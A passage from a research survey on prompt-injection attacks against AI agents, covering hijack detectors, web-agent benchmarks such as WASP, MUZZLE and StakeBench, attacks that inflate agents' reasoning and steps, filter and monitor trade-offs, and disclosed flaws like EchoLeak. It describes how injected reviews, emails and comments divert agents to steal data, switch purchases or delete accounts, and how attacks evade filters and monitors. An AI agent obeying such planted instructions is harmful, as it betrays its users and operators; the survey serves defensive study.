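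The best results from logs look far stronger for hijacking. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small model to read a completed run and mark where an injection entered and which later steps served the attacker. On 1,722 test runs, it detected 763 of 775 hijacks (98.5%) and raised 14 false alarms on the other 947. It raised none on the 218 runs in which the agent had seen an injection and resisted it. A simpler detector, which counted features such as outside recipients and suspicious keywords, detected 57.9% of the hijacks. When the agent served the attacker for only one or two steps and then returned to the user's task, the simpler detector found 11.1% of the hijacks, compared with 98.6% for DriftNet.

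Those brief hijacks matter because the user may still get what they asked for and so have no failed task to investigate. But DriftNet uses more than the agent's behaviour to detect them. The log it reads also includes the agent's stated reasons for each step and the text each tool returned, which contains the injected instruction. In nine of the 12 hijacks DriftNet missed, the step labelled as the injection contained no readable instruction. Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute this to errors in the generated data, but the pattern is also consistent with DriftNet relying heavily on the attacker's words.

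The data also make the task easier. One language model generated all the runs, and a simple lookup could separate hijacked runs from the rest with 86% accuracy using only regularities in the fictional users and organisations. DriftNet also receives a signal when an action involves an email address or website outside the user's known contacts. This helps it detect data theft, but not a hijack that involves only the user's colleagues.

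Other detectors, such as *TraceAegis* (2025), compare a run with a description of normal behaviour. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that TraceAegis has an F1 score above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alerts that are correct. Another log-based detector in the same comparison wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless runs.

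None of these studies ran one detector on both attacks against the same software agent, as researchers have done with robot arms. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, where they looked for loops, errors and irrelevant tool choices in ordinary runs of two assistants. Their best detector was 98% accurate on a stock-market assistant, using simple features such as the number of steps and tools. Part of that accuracy comes from the labels, because the researchers counted any run that used the same tool twice as a loop, and a count of tool calls reveals that almost directly.

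On the stock-market assistant, the detector missed 13 of 438 abnormal runs. The missed runs tended to be short detours, in which the agent chose an irrelevant tool without looping or causing an error. Pathak and colleagues don't report how many of the 438 were detours, so the miss rate for detours could be much higher than the overall 3%. An assistant hijacked into running one harmless, irrelevant function would leave a similar record, with normal length, no errors and no repeated steps.

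## Web agents that are diverted but do not finish the attacker's task

A web agent operates a browser for its user, reading pages, clicking and typing. An instruction hidden in a comment or a product review can make it drop the user's task and start on the attacker's. Many attacker tasks take several steps, and the agent may stop before completing them all. The hijack has then failed, and the run counts as disruption only if the agent also fails to do what the user asked.

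*WASP*, by Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues at Meta (2025), measures separately whether an agent is diverted and whether it completes the attacker's task. The tests run on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers manage code. The user asks for something easy, such as commenting on a GitLab issue or upvoting a Reddit post. The attacker is an ordinary member of the site, who can write posts and comments but can't change the page layout or anyone else's text. There are 21 attacker goals, including deleting the user's project, making the attacker a co-owner of it and changing the email address on the user's account. Pairing each goal with two user tasks and two fixed formats for the injected text gives 84 tests per agent.

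Fixed rules check the site at the end of each run to see whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal and whether it completed the user's task. Diversion is harder to define, so a language model, GPT-4o, reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the attack diverted the agent. Clicking a link because the injected text called for it counts as diversion. The table leaves out runs in which the researchers gave the agent extra defensive instructions.

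| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal reached | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, page text | 35% | 2% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool calls | 54% | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, page text | 32% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, page text and screenshots | 43% | 4% | 69% |
| o1, tool calls, setup in system message | 86% | 17% | 70% |
| o1, tool calls, setup in developer message | 58% | 15% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots | 58% | 6% | 56% |
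| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshots | 54% | 4% | 61% |

Newer models have replaced all of these. The study's main finding is the gap between the first two columns, which is easily lost when the study is cited. For example, *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for "attack success rates" of 16% to 86%, but those are the diversion rates. The attacker achieved their goal in 0% to 17% of runs.

### Where the runs break off

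Evtimov and colleagues describe a run in which the attacker's goal was to make the user's GitLab profile public. The user had asked a GPT-4o agent to comment on an issue, and the injected text claimed that the agent first had to visit another page. The agent went to the profile settings but didn't change anything there. When it tried to return to the user's task, it could no longer identify which issue the user meant. It searched through projects for an issue that seemed to fit but never posted the comment, so the failed hijack still disrupted the user's task.

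The agent's design probably explains much of this. At each step the model received only the current page, its address and the user's request. Once the agent left the issue, the model no longer had the attacker's text or the location of the user's task. In a run where the attack did succeed, an agent that was supposed to upvote a Reddit post followed the attacker's link to the account settings, typed in the attacker's email address and saved it. It then stopped without returning to the post.

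The researchers also labelled the actions of one GPT-4o agent by hand. In nearly half of cases, its first action after reading the injected text served the attacker. Later it sometimes returned to the user's task, and it often took irrelevant actions, even when its reasoning showed that it was still pursuing the attacker's goal. They concluded that the attacker was limited mainly by the agent's ability, not by the strength of the attack. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". Because the user is protected only by the agent's inability to complete the attack, the protection should weaken as agents improve.

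The results for two formats of injected text suggest that some diverted agents didn't finish the attacker's task because the instruction was badly delivered. One format put the instruction in plain words on the page, and the other put it inside a link. Links diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 81% of tests, but none of those runs reached the attacker's goal. Plain text diverted it in 11 of 42 runs (26%), and three reached the goal. This agent worked from screenshots, which may not have shown the whole link, so it could have followed the link without seeing what the attacker wanted next.

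### Whether an unfinished run is a disruption

Evtimov and colleagues report how many runs completed the user's task, but not how many of the diverted runs did. Their totals give a minimum for o1 in its more vulnerable setup. The attack diverted 72 of the 84 runs, 14 reached the attacker's goal, and 59 completed the user's task. Even if all 12 undiverted runs and all 14 successful hijacks completed the user's task, they would account for only 26 of the 59. At least 33 of the 58 runs that were diverted but didn't reach the attacker's goal must therefore have completed the user's task. So in most of those 58 runs, the attack neither hijacked nor disrupted the agent.

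The totals for other agents are less conclusive. Of the 42 Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs that were diverted but did not finish the attacker's task, anywhere from 9 to all 42 could have completed the user's task. None of the 45 diverted runs of GPT-4o-mini with tool calls reached the attacker's goal, and at least 20 of them must also have failed the user's task.

Even there, the attack may not have caused the failures, because the study doesn't report how often the agents fail these tasks without an attack. The researchers did test the agents without an attack, but on much harder tasks, and the agents completed only 2% to 21% of them. Some of WASP's diverted runs are clearly disruptions, like the lost GitLab comment, but we can't tell from the data how many. It would therefore be wrong to count the whole 86% as either disruption or hijacking.

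### What stronger attacks change

The WASP researchers wrote their short attack texts by hand and didn't adapt them to each agent. In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether better attacks would close the gap. Their automated system, also called MUZZLE, tailors attacks to a particular agent and revises them when they fail. They compared it with WASP's fixed templates on shared objectives at a simulated code-hosting site, forum and marketplace. In 10 runs per site, MUZZLE's attacks reached the attacker's goal 86.7% of the time, compared with 20% for WASP's templates.

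The difference is far too large to be chance, but the 86.7% comes from objectives that Syros and colleagues picked because they had already confirmed a complete attack on them. It therefore measures how reliably a successful attack can be repeated. Their main experiment gives a better idea of how often the system finds a successful attack. They ran a GPT-4o agent five times on each of 11 combinations of site and objective, and a run could include several attempts. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of 55 runs (78%) and achieved it in 18 (33%).

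Of the diverted runs, 42% reached the attacker's goal, compared with 4% and 8% for the two GPT-4o agents in WASP. The agents and tasks differed, but weak attacks probably explain a good part of the gap in WASP between diverting an agent and completing the attacker's goal. The stronger attacks could also affect sites other than the one containing the injected instruction. In one run, an instruction on the code-hosting site led the agent to sign in to the forum with the user's stored password and delete the user's forum account.

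MUZZLE's unfinished runs also show that lack of skill isn't the only reason agents stop. When the goal was to add a webhook (a setting that sends copies of a project's activity to an outside address), the agent adopted the goal in four of five runs but never completed it. The researchers attribute this to the long form it had to fill in. When the goal was to delete the user's forum account, GPT-4o adopted it in all five runs but completed it only once. It tended to stop as it came to the destructive step, which looks more like late caution than lack of skill.

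Other models were less cautious. Across three objectives on the forum, GPT-4o adopted the attacker's goal in 12 of 15 runs and finished the task in seven. GPT-4.1 finished the task in all 10 runs in which it adopted the goal, and the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B did so in all nine, although these numbers are small.

Whether a diverted agent finishes the attacker's task also depends on the software around the model. On the code-hosting site, GPT-4o finished 3 of the 11 attacks it took up in BrowserUse, where one model plans and acts. In Agent-E it finished 7 of 9. Agent-E has a planner that hands each step to a second component and receives only a report of whether the step succeeded, so the planner can't detect that an attacker has taken over the work.

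Syros and colleagues class the deletion of accounts and projects as attacks on availability, but they still score these attacks as hijacks. They measure only whether the agent adopts the attacker's goal and whether it completes that goal, so their results don't show how often the user's task also failed when the agent left the attacker's goal unfinished.

### More capable agents

The rate at which attackers reach their goals is a product:

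P(goal reached) = P(diverted) × P(goal reached | diverted).

Better agents could recognise more attacks and so be diverted less often, but they could also make fewer mistakes and so finish the attacker's task more often once diverted. For example, if an upgrade cuts the chance of diversion from 50% to 25% but raises the chance that a diverted agent finishes the task from 10% to 80%, the overall rate of hijacking rises from 5% to 20%.

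WASP reports results that suggest the second effect. The reasoning model o1 finished the attacker's task in 14 of 72 diverted runs (19%) in one setup and 13 of 49 (27%) in the other, more than any other agent in the table.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, tried to separate resistance from incompetence. They paired every attack with a harmless task that needs the same clicks or typing. If an agent avoids the unsafe action but completes the harmless version, they count a defence. If it fails at both, they drop the case. The attack success rate is

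*S* / (*S* + *R*),

where *S* is the number of unsafe actions completed and *R* the number of defences.

The study covered six open-source harnesses (the software that connects a model to the browser) and three kinds of attack, including harmful requests from the users themselves. Its published rates imply that Agent-E carried out the unsafe action in about 12% of all cases and Skyvern 2.0 in about 36%. The correction raises these figures to 20% and 42%. Some of Agent-E's apparent safety came from its inability to complete tasks, but it was still the most resistant of the six overall. This is compatible with MUZZLE's results, since an agent can be hard to divert and still tend to finish the attacker's task once diverted.

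For prompt injection alone, the corrected rates barely differ between older and newer models in the open-source harnesses:

| Model or product | Unsafe action completed under prompt injection |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.0% |
| Claude Computer Use (Haiku 4.5) | 16.7% |
| Gemini Computer Use (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 14.3% |

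Across the same models, safety training reduced the rate for harmful user requests from 32% for GPT-4o to 6% for GPT-5.2. The two commercial products, in the last two rows, resisted injection better than any model did on average in the open-source harnesses.

These rates overstate what the injected text achieved, because the agents often did the unsafe thing without it. Wu and colleagues included pages that contained the risky element but no hostile instruction, such as a credit-card field in a form for choosing courses. In the SeeAct harness, at least, an agent completed the unsafe action about as often on these pages (50.0%) as on pages with explicit injections (49.4%). Most of the tests also require only a click, a download or one submitted form, so they provide little evidence about the longer tasks that WASP's agents left unfinished.

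The TRAP benchmark for web agents, unrelated to the robot-arm attack of the same name, measures an even earlier point in an attack. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran six models on copies of sites such as Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They combined 18 user tasks with 35 injections, for 630 attacked runs per model. An attack counts as successful when the agent clicks the injected button or link. The researchers argue that this click is the security boundary because the attacker controls everything the agent reads on the next page. This measure is closer to WASP's measure of diversion than to its measure of whether the agent completes the attacker's goal.

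| Model | User's task completed, no attack | Clicked the attacker's button or link |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

GPT-5 was the best at the user's tasks and the hardest to divert. Llama 4 Maverick was the second hardest to divert, but it completed only 4 of the 18 tasks when it was not under attack, so its low diversion rate may again be due to incompetence. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, while those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 did so only 39.1% of the time.

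In 639 of the 3,780 attacked runs (17%), the agent encountered the injected text and later reached its 35-step limit. Korgul and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agents were looping. The injected text may have disrupted some of these runs, although it wasn't designed to. But Korgul and colleagues don't report how many runs reached the limit without an attack, and Llama 4 Maverick fails most of its tasks even then.

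Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from late 2026, reports that the model matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation in the document. Opus 5.5 is also better at operating a computer, so in this case greater ability did not come with more successful injections. However, the card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. The comparison with Opus 5 measures overall performance and doesn't separate diversion from completion, so it doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 would finish an attacker's long task once it had started.

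### Hijacks that leave the user's task done

WASP's agents often dropped the attacker's task partway, but an agent can also carry out both the attacker's task and the user's. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces StakeBench, a benchmark that measures this on a working copy of an online shop. The attacker can write reviews, set their ratings and edit sellers' product information. Attacks target the shopper, other sellers or the shop itself. They include switching a purchase, changing the delivery address, cancelling an order and publishing the shopper's personal details.

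The researchers tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the main experiment, they placed 13 kinds of attack in reviews across 12 product categories and ran each case three times, for a total of 468 runs per agent. A GPT-5 judge scored the runs and agreed with human reviewers on about 90% of its labels.

| Agent | Attacker's goal reached | User's task failed |
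|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | 42% | 23% |
| NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 37% |
| BrowserUse, GPT-5 | 53% | 19% |
| BrowserUse, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 45% |

For all four agents, hijacking succeeded more often than the user's task failed, which is possible because an agent can do both the attacker's task and the user's. In a subset of cases that the researchers also ran without an attack, the attacks raised the failure rate on the user's task by 16 to 27 percentage points.

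Wang and colleagues name the four possible outcomes, which match the cells of the four-outcome table for the invented office assistant. They call a successful attack that leaves the user's task intact "stealthy parasitism". They don't report how many runs fall into each category, but the detailed results allow an estimate. If an attack reaches its goal in a share *A* of runs and the user's task fails in a share *F*, the share of stealthy runs must lie between

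max(0, *A* − *F*) and min(*A*, 1 − *F*).

Applying this to each kind of attack on each agent and averaging gives the ranges below.

| Outcome | StakeBench's name | Share of attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal reached, user's task completed | Stealthy parasitism | 35% to 47% |
| Attacker's goal reached, user's task failed | Compounded failure | 8% to 19% |
| Attacker's goal missed, user's task failed | Misaligned disruption | 12% to 24% |
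| Attacker's goal missed, user's task completed | Robust behavior | 22% to 33% |

Between 65% and 86% of the successful hijacks therefore left the user's task complete. An operator who investigated only failed tasks would miss all of these hijacks, and between 40% and 76% of the failures they investigated would involve no successful hijack.

The scoring rules are generous, though, and can count a task as complete even when an attack changed the result. In one purchase-switching attack, the user had told the agent that it could buy a different product if the reviews recommended one, so buying the attacker's product counts as completing the task. A cancellation caused by a fake review can also count if the user had left the decision to the agent. When one attack got BrowserUse with GPT-5 to change the delivery address in 89% of runs, the judge recorded no task failures, although the parcel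 would have gone to the wrong place.

More than three-quarters of the runs in the 35% lower bound come from attacks that switch a purchase, cancel it or alter the order. Many of these users would have reason to complain once they knew what had happened. By a stricter standard, some of the runs are disruptions too. StakeBench shows that the agent's work looks finished when the run ends. A shopper will eventually notice that a parcel hasn't arrived, but may never find out that the agent bought the attacker's product because of a fake review.

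The benchmark also contains runs like WASP's, in which a hijack fails but still spoils the user's task. One attack was meant to make the agent post the shopper's order details in a public review. With NanoBrowser and GPT-5, it succeeded in 1 of 36 runs, but the shopper's task failed in 23. Only one of the 13 attacks was designed to disrupt, by sending the agent in circles between product pages. It worked in 44% to 61% of runs, depending on the agent, and the user's task failed in 67% to 78%.

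Whether an attack hijacks the agent unnoticed or makes it fail visibly depends partly on how close the attacker's goal is to the user's. Wang and colleagues varied this distance in one purchase-switching attack.

| Attacker's goal | BrowserUse: goal reached | BrowserUse: task failed | NanoBrowser: goal reached | NanoBrowser: task failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy another product of the same kind | 71% | 13% | 79% | 8% |
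| Buy a product of a different kind | 31% | 10% | 28% | 13% |
| Do something other than buy | 6% | 28% | 28% | 49% |

An attacker who asks for something close to the user's request is more likely to succeed and less likely to cause a failure that someone might investigate. When the attacker's goal is very different from the user's request, the attack mostly disrupts the agent's work without achieving that goal.

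The quiet hijack may become more common as agents become more reliable. In another test with BrowserUse, the same kind of attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started from the shop's home page and 97.2% when it started at the injected review. The difference seems to come from runs in which the agent failed before reaching the review, so an agent that searched and navigated without mistakes would meet the attack more often.

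## Agents made slow while their answers stay correct

An attacker who wants only disruption can also let the agent complete the user's task but make it cost ten times as much or take ten times as long. Counting failed tasks and completed hijacks does not detect this attack.

The looping attacks of 2024 also wasted computing, but the researchers measured them by how many tasks failed. Newer studies measure the steps, seconds and tokens an agent uses. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token. *Clawdrain* (2026) notes that evaluations rarely separate resource use from task completion and correctness, so high resource use doesn't by itself show that the answers stayed correct.

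### Slow answers from single models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate work before it answers. Companies often hide this work from users, but it still costs money. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed harmless but laborious decoy problems in documents that a model would consult to answer a question. The model worked through the decoy before answering the user.

The largest increase in reasoning tokens was 46-fold, for OpenAI's o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and every answer was still correct. But the ratio depends heavily on how easy the original question was. o1 normally used about 160 reasoning tokens on a SQuAD question, and 7,440 under attack. On a harder set of problems about assigning people to teams, the count rose sixfold, from 1,180 to 7,540. Across five sets of questions, the attack added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens each time,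 while the ratio ranged from 6 to 46.

Kumar and colleagues later tested three coding agents by placing decoys in project files. The agents' reasoning grew by up to 12.7 times, but the finished programs still passed all their tests. Newer models were no more resistant. Under attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 1,700 reasoning tokens, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900. Part of that rise may come from newer models reasoning longer in general.

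An attack confined to one response can't produce more tokens than the model's limit for a single response. If that limit is *M* tokens, an attack spread over *n* turns can produce up to *nM* tokens. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, exploited this with a malicious tool that made agents call it repeatedly before it returned the correct result. Across six models, output grew by a factor of between 65 and 658. The highest ratio again started from a small base, rising from 87 tokens to 57,255. With Llama 3.3 70B on one benchmark, 96.2% of attacked runs were both prolonged and successful, compared with a 98.1% success rate without the attack.

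### OTora's two stages

In that attack, the agent had already chosen the attacker's tool. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who first has to attract the agent's attention. The attacker controls a web page and can also place a short text where the agent will read it, such as an email, a shop listing or an instruction that other software passes to the agent.

In the first stage, the short text leads the agent to open the attacker's page. In the second, the page gives the agent a demanding problem and standing instructions that keep its later steps slow. The agent works on the problem and then returns to the user's task. The attack has two stages because agents often shorten or summarise what they read, so they might lose parts of a long text in a shop listing. Attackers can lay out their own page so that the agent reads all of it.

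The researchers tested a shopping agent, an email agent and an agent that operates a computer. The table shows the results once the agent had opened the page.

| Model | Agent | Time: no attack / attack | Growth in reasoning tokens | Task accuracy: no attack / attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Shopping | 18 s / 170 s | 5.1× | 92% / 94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Email | 17 s / 182 s | 5.3× | 93% / 93% |
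| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Computer | 20 s / 200 s | 5.7× | 91% / 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Shopping | 30 s / 325 s | 9.7× | 95% / 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Email | 30 s / 335 s | 9.9× | 95% / 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Computer | 38 s / 360 s | 10.8× | 95% / 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Shopping | 28 s / 310 s | 9.1× | 96% / 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Email | 28 s / 320 s | 9.3× | 96% / 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Computer | 34 s / 345 s | 10.0× | 96% / 96% |

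Delays grew about tenfold on all three models, even on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the number of reasoning tokens grew only five- or sixfold. That number is an average per step, so extra steps may account for the difference. Two more models, Qwen 2.5 32B and DeepSeek-V2 67B, gave results close to Llama's. All of these models are now old.

Each accuracy figure comes from 50 tasks. For the Llama shopping agent under attack, the 95% interval runs from 88% to 99.5%, so the attack could have lowered accuracy by a few points without the test showing it, though a large drop would have been visible.

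### A disruption that depends on steering

OTora's first stage is a small hijack, because it succeeds only if the agent opens a page the attacker chose. Li and colleagues estimate the success of the whole attack by multiplying the chance that the agent opens the page by the chance that it then works on the problem. The result is 87% (95% × 92%) for the Llama shopping agent with white-box access and 48% (58% × 82%) for GPT-3.5 Turbo with black-box access. The disruption can't succeed more often than the hijack it contains, and most of the difference between the two models comes from the hijack. UDora, an existing hijacking method, succeeded almost as often in the first stage on the Llama agent, at 94%.

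The argument that failure is the easier target assumes an attacker who accepts any failure, while OTora's attacker has to avoid most of them. An agent that takes a wrong action or refuses to continue may stop early, which also ends the computing bill. Li and colleagues count an early stop as a success for the defence. Their search for the text on the attacker's page therefore rewards three properties:

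Score = growth in reasoning + fidelity to the user's task − variation between runs.

Rewarding only growth in reasoning still made the Llama shopping agent's reasoning grow 9.8-fold, but the agent took up the problem in only 52% of runs and its accuracy fell to 90%. With all three reward terms, it took up the problem in 92% of runs and its accuracy was 96%. The attacker needs a text that keeps the agent busy without making its answers wrong, which is a narrower goal than making the agent fail.

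That precision makes the attack hard to reuse. The researchers normally optimised both texts for each task. When they reused texts made for one shopping task on 50 others, overall success fell from 87% to 31% on Llama and from 48% to 19% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

It also makes the attack expensive to build. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the first stage cost about $10 for a shopping task. The second used nearly 20 million tokens over 900 trial runs, an average of 21,000 tokens per run, which costs one to three cents at the prices the study uses. If a slowed run costs the victim about that much, the attacker would have to slow more than 1,000 runs before the victim's bill matched the cost of building the attack. Attacking a single task is therefore a poor way to waste the victim's money, although it could still be worthwhile if the delay itself does harm.

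An attacker doesn't always need a separate hijack to slow an agent down. In *OverThink*, the decoy problem sits in a document the model was going to read anyway. The attack still involves some steering, because the model has to work on a problem its user never set.

### Agents that misjudge whether they have finished

An attacker can also prolong a run without sending the agent anywhere new. Many agents decide for themselves when a task is complete, based partly on what they have read. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inserted text that made agents judge a finished task incomplete. They began with ten kinds of text, including false progress reports, fake official demands for more checking, and praise for carrying on.

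The researchers ran one agent design on eight models, with 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools. The ten kinds of text made the agents take 2.33 times as many steps as normal on average. The researchers then built LoopTrap, an automated system that probes a model's tendencies with four trivial questions, writes a text for the particular task and revises it if it fails. With LoopTrap, the agents took 3.57 times as many steps on average, and up to 25 times as many, and used 3.93 times as many tokens on average.

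These results reflect a persistent attack, in which LoopTrap had up to 20 rounds of three attempts for each model and task. In 86% of cases, it found a text that at least doubled the number of steps. The average increase by model ranged from 2.5 times for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.3 times for Gemini 3 Pro.

Success varied between models because they respond to different reasons for continuing. With the original ten kinds of text, a fake official demand made Kimi K2 Thinking take 2.8 times as many steps, but an instruction to keep verifying its own checks did not increase its steps (0.94 times). Grok 4 took 3.8 times as many steps with the fake demand and 3.9 times as many with the instruction.

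How much an agent slows down depends on the task, because some tasks have a clearer end than others. An agent can check the answer to a calculation and stop, but it can always look for another source on a historical question. The fake official demand led to 3.58 times as many steps on technology questions and 1.68 times as many on mathematics, though each group had just eight tasks.

The text also has to fit the task. On a geography question that normally took six steps, GPT-4o ignored a generic text and finished in seven, but it took 24 steps when the text referred to the question's subject. LoopTrap's attacker therefore also has to be precise, although the aim is only to waste effort.

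Xu and colleagues simulated the tools' replies and didn't measure task accuracy, so their results are weaker evidence than OTora's that a slowed agent still answers correctly. In the geography example, at least, the agent gave the same answer after 24 steps as after seven.

### When a slowdown becomes a failure

Suppose an assistant normally completes a task in six steps, each taking five seconds and 500 tokens. Tokens cost $50 per million, the price Kumar and colleagues give for Claude Fable 5. The operator stops any run after 20 steps or four minutes.

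| Run | Steps needed | Time needed | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6 | 30 s | Completed | $0.15 |
| Three times as many steps | 18 | 90 s | Completed | $0.45 |
| Four times as many steps | 24 | 120 s | Stopped after 20 steps | $0.50 |
| Ten times the reasoning per step | 6 | 300 s | Stopped after 240 s | $1.20 |

A slowed task counts as a failure once it takes 3.3 times the usual number of steps (20/6) or eight times the usual duration (240/30). Below both thresholds, the operator sees only completed tasks. If every task took three times as many steps, an operator running 10,000 tasks a day would pay $4,500 instead of $1,500, with no new failures. A step cap alone would also miss the most expensive run in the table, which takes only six steps.

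An agent may finish the user's task before its run reaches the step limit. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studies customers who deliberately waste the resources of a company that provides agents for a flat fee. In one case, tool calls rose from 5 to 200, at which point the step limit ended the run, but the original task still passed its checks. Across the selected tasks, some of which were run on Claude Sonnet 5, requests to outside services rose by up to 94 times and every attacked run passed. Because the customer still gets a finished task, the harm appears only in the provider's costs.

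Delay can matter more than money for a robot. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) describes attacks that use readable signs to prolong the reasoning of models that choose driving actions from camera images. The strongest sign made one model take 6.96 times as long on average across 3,000 road images. A printed sign placed in front of a robotic vehicle's camera made three models take 2.0 to 4.7 times as long.

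In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to choose an action with random text in view and 47.7 seconds with an attack sign in view. Eight seconds is already too long for steering in traffic, so the threat is more realistic for slower decisions, such as whether a delivery robot should change its route. A correct decision can still cause an accident if it arrives too late. The researchers counted a slowdown as successful whether or not the decision changed.

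### What budgets, filters and monitors cost

The simplest protection is a budget for reasoning, time or tool calls. Li and colleagues discuss budgets but don't test them. A tight budget cuts off difficult tasks that need long reasoning, while a loose one still allows a slow attack. In the worked example, a harmless task that needed 22 steps would fail under the 20-step cap. An attacker can also adapt by adding less work to each step and spreading it over more steps.

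They did test two other defences on the Llama shopping agent, with 50 tasks. A relevance filter scored fetched text from 0 to 1 and discarded anything below a threshold. A run-time monitor stopped the agent if any step used far more reasoning than the average for harmless runs, measured in standard deviations.

| Defence | Attack succeeds | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 95% correct, 100% allowed to finish |
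| Filter, threshold 0.3 | 78% | 89% correct |
| Filter, threshold 0.7 | 48% | 64% correct |
| Filter, threshold 0.9 | 22% | 41% correct |
| Monitor, 3 standard deviations | 80% | 93% allowed to finish |
| Monitor, 2 standard deviations | 70% | 84% allowed to finish |
| Monitor, 1 standard deviation | 38% | 55% allowed to finish |

Neither defence stopped most of the attacks without also spoiling a large share of harmless tasks. The filter performed poorly because the search had chosen texts that looked relevant to the task, and the monitor did so because the standing instructions spread the extra reasoning over several steps. Attacks that the monitor missed still increased reasoning by 8.5 to 9.6 times.

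The trade-off looks worse when attacks are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 tasks carry the attack, the monitor set at two standard deviations would prevent about two slowdowns and stop about 158 harmless tasks.

*OverThink* reports a similar drawback to filtering. When the decoy was closely woven into a document, a filter based on GPT-4o removed the slowdown but also removed information the model needed, so accuracy fell from 60% to between 30% and 40% (the study gives both figures).

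Stopping an attacked run saves money but leaves the user without an answer. Han and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, switching to a smaller model or a short, fixed procedure when a run nears its budget. This could keep a robot responsive, but a hard task would be switched to the simpler method just when it needed more thought.

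## Harm in deployed systems

Almost all experiments so far ran on simulators, test accounts or copies of websites. Disclosures about released products are better evidence of what an attacker could gain from a real hijack and, in one case, of what an attacker probably did. Researchers have found many flaws in popular agents that could allow disruption, but they tested those flaws only on their own installations.

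### Hijacking flaws in released products

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In June 2025, the security start-up Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider steal data from Copilot by sending one email, without the user clicking anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the email was worded as if for the employee who received it, which got it past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. It also covered many workplace topics, so Copilot would retrieve it in answer to many ordinary questions. Copilot then wrote private data into the address of an image, and the user's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image.

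The attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any emails or files it had retrieved. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*).

Aim's researchers found the flaw by reverse-engineering Copilot over about three months, and reported it in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft took five months to fix it. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and Aim knew of no victims. Neither account explains how Microsoft checked. A victim might not have noticed the attack, because the email could also instruct Copilot never to cite the email as a source.

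A year later, Microsoft (2026) disclosed a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action. This product runs a coding agent on GitHub, where programmers share code, to review proposed changes or respond to bug reports. The agent works on a temporary machine that may also hold access keys for other services. Anthropic had removed the keys from the environment where the agent runs commands, but the agent's tool for reading files could still reach them. A hostile comment could therefore lead the agent to reveal the project's Anthropic key and possibly other credentials. In Microsoft's laboratory test, the attack disguised the key, which got it past both the model's safety training and GitHub's scanner for leaked credentials.

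Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it six days later. Microsoft does not describe any theft through the flaw. A thief could have used the key to run models at the owner's expense, so this hijack could have caused a large bill, a harm more often associated with plan disruption.

Microsoft's researchers began investigating because they saw attackers planting instructions in public GitHub projects that used agents from several companies. In one project, an attacker disguised the instructions as a feature request. The agent followed them and proposed a change that, if accepted, would have stolen login tokens from visitors to a documentation website. The project was a copy of the real one, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for testing.

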